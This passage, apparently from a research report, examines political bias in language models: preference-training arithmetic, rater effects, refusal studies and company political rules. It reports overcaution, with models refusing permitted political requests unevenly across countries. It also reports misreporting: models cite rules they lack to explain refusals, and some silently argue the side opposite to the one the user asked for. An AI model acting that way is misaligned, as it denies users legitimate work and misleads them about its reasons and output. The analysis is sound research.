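*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, seems to contradict this. It gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the shares of Americans who had picked them. Its score for each question is 1 when the two distributions match, and falls the further answers would have to move along the scale to make them match. If most Americans answered "a great deal", a model that favors "a fair amount" therefore scores higher than one that favors "not at all".

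In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar says the study found that models trained only on the internet tend towards the views of less educated, lower-income or conservative people. Other researchers have since cited the study as evidence that base models lean right and that tuning moves them left, although its scores are less dramatic than these descriptions suggest.

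| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| ada (OpenAI, small, base) | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI, small, tuned) | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

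All four base models were closest to moderates. Three were slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals, and davinci was about equally close to both. Among the tuned models, text-davinci-003 was clearly closest to liberals. AI21's tuned model was still closest to moderates but was now closer to liberals than to conservatives. The order of the three groups barely changed for OpenAI's smallest tuned model.

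The table also shows that text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group, including liberals. "Moved left" is therefore an incomplete description, because the model moved away from every group, though least from liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people in any group disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. On religion, even this model was closer to conservatives.

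So the two studies conflict less than it seems. They agree that tuning can push a model further left. For OLMo 3, the example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, each time in the left-wing direction. The studies differ on how models lean before tuning, but much of that difference probably comes from how they measured slant. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the American public, while Ceron and colleagues asked whether models supported or opposed policies taken from European voting quizzes. A base model that favours public health care about as often as the average American does would count as representative in the first study and left-leaning in the second.

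Base models also answer questionnaires badly, spreading their probability over several options. Such an answer is fairly close to everyone's and often closest to those of people in the middle. Some of the moderation that Santurkar and colleagues measured may therefore have been noise, like the smallest Gemma model's central score on the Political Compass. The models' age may also matter, since the 2023 study covered systems trained on older and differently filtered web text.

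Later comparisons of base and tuned models have found different shifts. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found tuned models lean further left. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of its questions and reversed the direction on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the clearest effect was a rise in the share of neutral answers, from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model, from zero to 11.4% in a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model.

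A model tuned to give more neutral answers may still contain the political associations it learned earlier. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers artificially strengthened single features inside a model while it wrote about diversity programmes. Strengthening a feature linked to anti-Biden rhetoric made the base model write dismissively, and strengthening one linked to progressive advocacy made it write as an advocate. The tuned version of the same model wrote balanced text both times, with only a slight change of framing. This suggests that tuning left the political features in place but mostly stopped them from affecting the text. The finding comes from one model, but it would explain how a base model's slant can survive inside a chatbot that usually sounds neutral.

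### How a 60:40 split among raters can become 98:2

Preference training can also create a slant even when all the raters are honest and a sizeable minority of each political group disagrees with its majority. Suppose raters compare two versions of the earlier speech for stricter immigration limits, one full of rebuttals (A) and one plain (B). If 70% of the raters are liberals, three quarters of whom prefer A, and 30% are conservatives, a quarter of whom prefer A, then A wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the comparisons.

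By the reward model's formula, given earlier, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. With *p* for the share who prefer it,

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

If the developers trained the chatbot only for higher scores, it would end up giving the single top-scoring answer every time, and it might also find strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible compromise has an exact form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give with β defined the other way up:

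new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when one answer is divided by the other:

new odds of A over B = original odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either speech, and 60% of raters preferred the hedged one. At β = 1, the odds of the hedged speech are 1.5 to 1, so the chatbot writes it 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.5, the odds are 1.5 squared, and the chatbot writes the hedged speech 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot writes the hedged speech 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the plain one.

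The original odds matter as well, as a few other cases show.

| Original model, A:B | Raters, A:B | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 98:2 |
| 20:80 | 60:40 | 27:73 | 94:6 |
| 80:20 | 50:50 | 80:20 | 80:20 |

With a weak penalty, a modest majority of raters can reverse a strong tendency in the original model. In the last row, where the raters are evenly split, the original slant does not change. A company that recruits a perfectly balanced panel of raters will avoid adding a slant of this kind, but removing one that came from pretraining takes training aimed at that slant.

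An ideal training process would end at this point. Real training usually stops earlier, and a reward model has to estimate how raters would judge prompts they never saw. Methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, have the same ideal end point but also reach it only approximately. Still, the arithmetic fits what Santurkar and colleagues saw in text-davinci-003, whose answers had collapsed onto the most common opinion among liberals and moderates. OpenAI has not published enough about that model's training to confirm that this was the cause.

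### Who supplies the ratings

If small majorities count for so much, it matters who the raters are. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, were mostly young people with a college degree, and hardly any were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans, and that all the models represented people over 65 poorly. The match suggests that raters may have shaped the models' views, but Santurkar and colleagues don't treat it as proof, because OpenAI never disclosed who rated its commercial models. The base models also represented older people poorly, and raters can't have caused that because base models are trained before any ratings are used.

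In November 2025, Ali, Zhao and colleagues published *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a study that deliberately varied the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

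The team then trained separate versions of seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings had a similar lead over those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were 3 to 4 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Raters who already find most responses considerate may give the training less to correct.

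These effects of who does the rating are real but small, and they aren't effects on political slant. Ali and colleagues never tested whether a model trained on conservatives' ratings writes a better speech for stricter immigration limits. The liberal and conservative versions did not differ significantly in toxicity. Another model, GPT-4o mini, did the scoring, and its scores were checked against human experts on only 50 responses. Agreement within each political group was also low, so "what conservatives prefer" was an average of widely differing ratings.

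How the developers combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they were. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the team's scale. Replacing each response's ratings with the majority verdict reduced it by only 0.158, and keeping only the responses on which everyone agreed reduced it by 0.039. The last reduction was small partly because the raters disagreed so often that requiring unanimity discarded most of the data. The amount of data doesn't explain the majority vote's weaker result, because averaging also left one rating per response and reduced toxicity by 0.229. Unlike averaging, a majority vote treats a 60:40 split as if it were unanimous.

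### A left lean from training on facts

In these examples, the slant starts with people who prefer one kind of answer. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the influence of such preferences. They first tested three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

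They then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. The training data came from four sets: school-level science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. They used each set to train Pythia models of three sizes, producing 12 reward models. Eleven of the 12 scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

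Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one set of facts and less than 1% of the others. The lean appeared even though they removed this content before training. Style might explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could confuse the two. The team tested this by training a very simple model on short runs of words alone, and it reproduced the pattern for the 4,000 obvious facts but not for the other three sets. The lean could also come from the political statements, because GPT-3.5 may have written the left-leaning ones more persuasively, and the team warns about relying on generated text.

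Or perhaps the truth itself favours the left. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, reads the experiment this way. Honest models accept the scientific consensus on climate and vaccines, the argument goes, and people on the right reject it more often, so training for honesty will look like a left-wing slant. The results by topic don't fit this well. The advantage of left-leaning statements was about three and a half times as large on labour unions as on climate change, although the value of unions is hardly a settled scientific fact. On taxes and the death penalty, the truth-trained models preferred the right-leaning statements. (Whether accuracy and balance must conflict in principle is a separate question.)

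Fulay and colleagues did not establish the source of the lean, but suspected that the models might have picked up political associations in pretraining. Later work makes this more plausible. Christian and colleagues looked at ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama gave them to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across 54 such prompts, the Llama group gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and the Gemma group to words about relationships. The pretrained models they were built on already showed the same difference.

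The researchers also trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap between the models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two. The reward model also starts out as a language model, so a base model enters the formula for preference training twice, once as the original probability and again through the reward model's scores.

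Christian and colleagues measured achievement and relationships, so their results aren't direct proof about politics. But the models Fulay trained for truthfulness all started from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile. Of the four pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues sampled, the Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. The exception for taxes may also come from the pretraining text, since taxation was a typical subject of the right-leaning documents. Repeating Fulay's experiment with base models trained on politically different text would test this.

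Hagendorff's second argument, about harmlessness, doesn't depend on the truth experiment. Developers tell models to avoid harm, discrimination and exclusion. They rarely tell them to respect authority, tradition or the sacred, which conservatives tend to count as moral matters alongside harm and fairness. This selection tilts the answers even if every rater applies the instructions faithfully. The argument fits OLMo 3's fine-tuning set, whose lopsided example answers use the vocabulary of stereotypes and inclusion. But OLMo 3's base model already had a slant, which fits less well with Hagendorff's claim that the slant comes from later training. Calling the slant "inevitable" is also too strong, since Google's Gemini has been through safety training too, and the Americans who rated its answers saw no noticeable left slant.

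## How refusals arise and which political requests they block

Safety training can slant a model's answers or make it refuse to answer. Refusals can also come from the system prompt or from filters. The refusal message often looks the same in all three cases, so researchers look for the source by changing one part of the system and checking whether the refusals change.

### Training, standing instructions and filters

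A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests may also decline harmless ones that look similar. A request for a protest flyer, for instance, shares some words with a request for help starting a riot. Because the model picks its words by probability, it may refuse the same flyer request three times out of five.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides good evidence of this learned caution. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with the cloud services' filters switched off and a system prompt that told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Several models still refused about a third of some kinds of political request. Because the filters were off and the prompt contained no restrictive instruction, the refusals most likely came from training.

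A model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer adds, can strongly affect whether it carries out a request. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that measures how often models complete requests for controversial writing, tested xAI's Grok 4 Fast, then retested it at xAI's request after the company changed the system prompt. The share of requests completed rose from 77.5% to 94.1% when the model reasoned before answering, and from 77.9% to 97.9% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the old prompt caused the earlier failures, since an instruction to comply can also override caution learned in training.

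Refusals from filters tend to look different from refusals learned in training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals into three types: error refusals, where an error message replaces the response; canned refusals, where the same text is returned for many different questions; and generated refusals, which have their own wording. The first two suggest a filter, and the third suggests training. The wording is only a clue, because a model can also learn a stock phrase. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often gave the Oversight Board little more than "I can't help with that", even with the filters off.

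OpenAI lets developers use its moderation filter separately from its models, so outsiders can test the two side by side. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this repeatedly during the summer of 2025, giving the filter Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. Refusal rates across the systems ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, but they changed without any announcement or new model name. In August, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject, though the timing doesn't show that the bill was the cause.

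### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Models often explain their refusals, and the explanations can be false. When the Oversight Board asked for flyers criticising Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Claude Sonnet 4 declined four times out of five. In one refusal, it said the restriction covered any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule when it refused flyers about Xi Jinping, but it wrote every flyer the Board requested about Trump, Charles and Erdoğan. As far as the Board could tell, neither model had the rule it cited.

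A model generates its explanation for a refusal like the rest of its response, by choosing probable next words. Once a response has opened with an apology, a mention of policy, safety or the law is likely to follow, whether or not any of these contributed to the refusal. The model has no record of its own training to consult. If a separate filter blocked the request, the model may not have been involved in the decision.

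The stated reason can still suggest what to test. If a rule about world leaders had caused the refusals, replacing Erdoğan with Trump would have made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned laws against insulting the monarch in almost all of the requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, so the model may well have learned to associate those kings with those laws. But a user who sees a single refusal has nothing to compare it with and can easily believe a confident explanation.

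### How refusals can be a form of slant

Suppose two models each receive 500 political requests from the left and 500 from the right. The first refuses 50 from each side. The second refuses 100 from the right and none from the left. Both refuse 10% of all requests, but the second refuses one in five requests from the right.

The overall refusal rate also depends on the share of requests from each side. If 80% of the requests came from the left, the second model would refuse only 4% of the total and would look more permissive than the first, even though it treated right-wing users just as badly as before. A test for slant therefore has to report refusals separately for each side, as tests with matched requests do.

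A test for uneven refusals also needs enough requests. A model that refuses 10% of requests from each side has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of refusing none of ten requests from one side. With ten requests per side, two refusals on one side and none on the other would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats the sides differently.

One-sided refusals occur in practice. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, wrote scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the countries' names and kept every other fact the same. They gave 5,600 such pairs to seven models, all of which treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. For some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. Comparing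 only the completed answers would have missed this.

### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The Oversight Board wanted to know whether laws against criticising rulers affect what models write for people in other countries. It chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

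Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. With ten models and five repetitions, this made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response. The Board sent the requests in English in March 2026 from an Australian internet address.

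An automatic classifier identified refusals and matched human judgement on 97% of a fresh sample. The broad definition of refusal included flyers that praised their target and answers that gave both sides of a yes-or-no question without choosing one.

On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The plausible range was 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The models also differed widely from one another.

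| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests but treated the two groups almost alike. Gemini 3 Pro's average over both groups was lower, at about 15%, but nearly all its refusals protected governments that punish criticism. Google's other model, Gemini 3 Flash, refused nothing, so the difference isn't simply a matter of company policy. (The Board's separate table on Taiwan gives conflicting figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. The two sets agree if that table has its row labels in the wrong order.)

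Taiwan does not fit well with the theory that models have absorbed restrictive laws. It has strong protections for free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Turkey enforces laws against insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Erdoğan. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training, which often, but not always, matches what the law restricts.

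Concern for the user's safety could also explain some of the gap. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned and didn't indicate that the user was in Australia. A protester in Thailand can go to prison for a flyer against the king. Consistent with this explanation, models refused flyers more often than limericks. But the same caution would deny a flyer to someone organising a lawful demonstration in Brisbane, which is the harm that worries the Board.

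For opinions, the refusal rate was 41% in both groups. Some of these "refusals" were balanced answers that many users would prefer to a yes or no. When models did choose, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The second result doesn't necessarily mean approval, because 57% of the 232 responses that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses about permissive ones. On job performance, the two groups did not differ significantly.

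These opinion results depend heavily on the models that rarely refused. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast produced most of the difference on support, while Llama and the two DeepSeek models produced most of the difference on protest. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about Chinese authorities were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers 84% of the time for China and 2% of the time for Turkey, so a general reluctance to criticise governments can't explain its answers.

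Models refused almost all requests involving violence, with refusal rates of 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast was the exception, refusing 61% of these requests for the permissive group and 89% for the restrictive group, although it had written every non-violent flyer and limerick.

The Board tested models through cloud services, so its figures may not match what people see in chatbots. It used few prompts, one language and one location, and it didn't compare the four kinds of target. It also could not identify the cause of the gap it found. Suzor, a Board member, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. Training text is another possible cause. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a *Nature*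 study that found government influence over non-English text can carry over into American models. However, that study compared answers in different languages, whereas the Board found its gap in English alone.

### SpeechMap and the choice of requests

SpeechMap asks models to write contentious material and has another model label each response as complete, evasive or a denial. A model's score is the share of its responses labeled complete. By its 2026 update, SpeechMap had collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. Roughly 64% were complete, 28% denials and 7% evasive.

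In that update, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it did not, so it failed about 21 times as often without reasoning. SpeechMap suggests two explanations: the training that teaches a model to reason may have changed its refusals as a side effect, or xAI may have adjusted the model's behaviour only in reasoning mode. Grok 4 Fast, however, did slightly better without reasoning after xAI changed the system prompt. Grok 4.20's low score without reasoning moved xAI from first place among developers to second, behind the French company Mistral AI.

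The scores also depend on the judge. SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast after comparing several candidates. On 400 responses drawn equally from each category, a sample with far more borderline cases than usual, most candidates agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. Rejudging the full collection with Grok changed about 5% of the labels, and 97% of those changes moved a response into or out of the "evasive" category. Only 849 responses switched between complete and denial. Judges evidently recognise plain refusals but disagree about whether a watered-down speech fulfils the request.

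Most of these changes cancelled out, and the overall share of complete responses fell by only 0.14 percentage points, but some models' shares changed much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning, fell from 34.9% to 29.0%, while Microsoft's Phi-3-mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. A five-point gap between two models may therefore come from the choice of judge, but the gap between Grok 4.20's two modes is far too large for that. The new judge comes from xAI, whose models compete for first place, but no Grok model is among the largest gains that SpeechMap lists.

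In Anthropic's own test, described earlier, no model refused more than 9% of requests. In SpeechMap's, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to complete about 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 71%. Much of the difference probably comes from the requests. Anthropic's paired mainstream positions from opposite sides, while SpeechMap's are designed to find the limits of what a model will write. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary political requests and 60% of highly provocative ones. The same model would refuse 7.8% of requests in a test where a tenth are provocative, and 48.4% in a test where four fifths are.

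The two tests also treat evasive answers differently. SpeechMap counts them as failures, while Anthropic's refusal rate covers requests that the model declined, and evasive answers lower a separate score for even-handedness. Anthropic also gave its own models their usual system prompt, which can change how often they refuse. Neither test measures how often a model refuses an average user, which would require a sample of what people actually ask.

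Even the ranking of developers can reverse from one test to another. *New Report* (2025), from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 above the Google and Mistral models for openness to controversial requests. An earlier SpeechMap leaderboard of 19 developers ranked Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. Both projects rated xAI's models highly. For the other developers, a claim that one company "censors more" means little unless the reader knows which requests were tested.

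### Refusals by language and by country

Refusals also occur when the user only wants information. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The models refused in 3.3% of 156,486 responses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern is more useful now than the individual rates.

The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but the language in which they refused most often was Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. With its default filters on, Gemini refused more often than with most of them off, and it refused especially often about people from the United States and other developed countries. The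 two Gemini set-ups used different versions of the model, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

The form of the refusals offers some evidence about their source. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages, while GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Baidu's Wenxiaoyan returned canned texts. Noels and colleagues infer that the companies behind these models were using filters, in some cases apparently with their domestic audience in mind. Every model also produced individually worded refusals, some of which were harmless, such as a reply that the model did not recognise a minor politician, which may have been true.

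A model can also avoid a subject by leaving out facts. Noels and colleagues checked whether each description mentioned crimes, human rights violations or achievements that at least 80% of the models had reported. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions, so counting refusals alone would have made it look open. This evidence is weaker than that on refusals, because Wenxiaoyan generally gave shorter answers and the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the models were also Western, so the 80% threshold partly reflects what Western models mention.

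### Posts that argue for the wrong side

A model can even evade a request by arguing the opposite of what the user asked for. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested for this in a chapter of *That Violates My Policies*, a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They turned 50 news headlines into 264 opinion questions and asked four models to write social media posts arguing "yes" and posts arguing "no".

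No model refused any request. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each argued "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes", the two models argued "no" 11% and 13% of the time. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash argued the opposite side in at most 6% of cases. When asked to argue against preserving $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, DeepSeek instead called public broadcasting a lifeline for education.

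Greene and Shapiro treat these reversals as a mild form of moderation, but some may have been mistakes. The prompt told the model to find the arguments for one answer and then write a post that never mentioned the question, which made it easy to lose track of the required side. Some of the positions were also strange, such as that event organisers should not always put safety first. When asked only to answer the questions directly, GPT-4o and DeepSeek reversed a requested "no" just 3% and 4% of the time.

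The subjects of the reversals suggest that mistakes aren't the whole explanation. DeepSeek defended China's conduct when asked to accuse it of destabilising the Middle East, and GPT-4o reversed four of five posts meant to argue against free speech principles. However, several topics had only five questions, and the automatic check of which side a post took was 89% accurate. The experiment shows that reversals happened without notice to the user, but not how many were due to reluctance.

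### Election questions in the 2026 midterms

Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms. Refusals had already become rare for practical questions about voting. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put questions about ten states to six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online manipulation. In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were accurate and complete. The other 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong, so almost none of the answers can have been refusals. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete.

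When models did answer, their answers weren't always usable. Most of the models, for example, gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to correct a signature problem on a mail ballot, a mistake that could keep someone's vote from being counted.

The models also rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of their English answers to leading questions on subjects such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. Gemini 3.5 Flash hedged in 18% of its answers and Meta's Muse Spark in 22%, while no other model hedged in more than 4%. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

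Chatbots were more hesitant to say whom to vote for. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles County, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked how to fill it in, and Claude initially declined (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But this hesitancy varied across chatbots and conversations. McQue (2026) reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates.

The most conspicuous refusal of the campaign came in late October, when AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, would not say who won the 2020 election, though it named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. It told users to consult the official results instead, according to *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026). Google blamed a "technology gap", and the problem soon appeared to be fixed.

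Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that Google's separate Gemini app named Joe Biden as the winner. Molloy (2026) reported in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that AI Mode also gave a direct answer to journalists whose connections appeared to come from Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. A model's training doesn't change with the user's location, so the refusal more likely came from an instruction or filter for American users than from caution learned in training. AI Mode had also declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election, which would fit a broad block on American election questions. However, such a block would not explain why AI Mode answered questions about 2016 and 2024, and nobody outside Google can check the company's account. The missing answer was the one result that Trump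 still disputes, so the refusal favoured one side even if it was accidental.

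## How company rules and government demands set the default

Companies decide in advance what a chatbot should do when someone asks for its opinion on abortion, or for a speech that argues only for stricter immigration limits. They write these decisions down as rules, then put the rules into the system prompt or train the model to follow them. Governments now try to influence these rules too. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys, and one of its agencies has proposed treating some political steering as consumer deception.

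### What the companies tell their models to do

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all published rules on political topics, and they mostly agree that, by default, a model should lay out the main views on a contested question and not push one of them. They differ more on what should happen when the user wants something else.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT should start from an objective point of view, describe the significant positions fairly and have no agenda of its own. It may write general political persuasion, but not material designed to manipulate the politics of a particular person or demographic group. The woman preparing for the town debate could therefore get her speech, but not a set of messages written to exploit the fears of elderly widows in her town.

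Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side and keeps quiet about politics at work. It says Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks for one directly, Claude can decline while admitting that it has a view. Claude should also be willing to make the best case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that the position's supporters would accept.

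Google's guidelines for the Gemini app put the user's directions first. Gemini should write one-sided text on request without judging the user. If a user asks for an "opinion" without giving their own, Gemini should offer a range of views.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. The one released with Grok 4 in July 2025 told the model to look for sources from all sides and to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased. It also let Grok ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question. That is the clearest difference between the four. The other companies let the user override a neutral default, while xAI let Grok override the user, probably because people like to demand one-word verdicts and post the results.

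OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against false balance where the evidence is clear. This is sensible, but whoever applies the rule still has to make the hardest decision, which is whether the evidence is clear. For example, economists disagree on the factual question of whether immigration lowers the wages of low-paid workers, and a model that treats it as settled either way will look slanted to somebody.

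### How instructions and traits change a model's answers

The system prompt is the quickest way to apply a rule, because a company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. In the best-documented case of such a rewrite going wrong, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt in July 2025 telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was praising Adolf Hitler in replies on the social network X, and xAI deleted the line.

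xAI's later explanation blamed other instructions. A code change had fed Grok an outdated set of them for 16 hours, and after testing the wording piece by piece, the company identified the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In a conversation among extremists, Grok did just that.

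The New York Times looked for less dramatic changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok. It found that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. In the same week, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next version named low birth rates instead. A company can evidently change a chatbot's politics overnight with an instruction, but it may not get the change it wanted.

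Training towards described traits takes longer and is harder for outsiders to see. In the post on political bias discussed earlier, Anthropic says it writes short first-person descriptions of how Claude should behave, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to them. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is not producing rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views or serve as propaganda.

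The two traits can conflict with the rule about making the best case for a position. A good debate speech is meant to change people's views, and the word "unduly" doesn't specify how much persuasion is too much. A model trained on such a sentence may learn to refuse, or to add rebuttals the woman didn't ask for, even if nobody at the company intended either.

### Training a model to treat opposite sides alike

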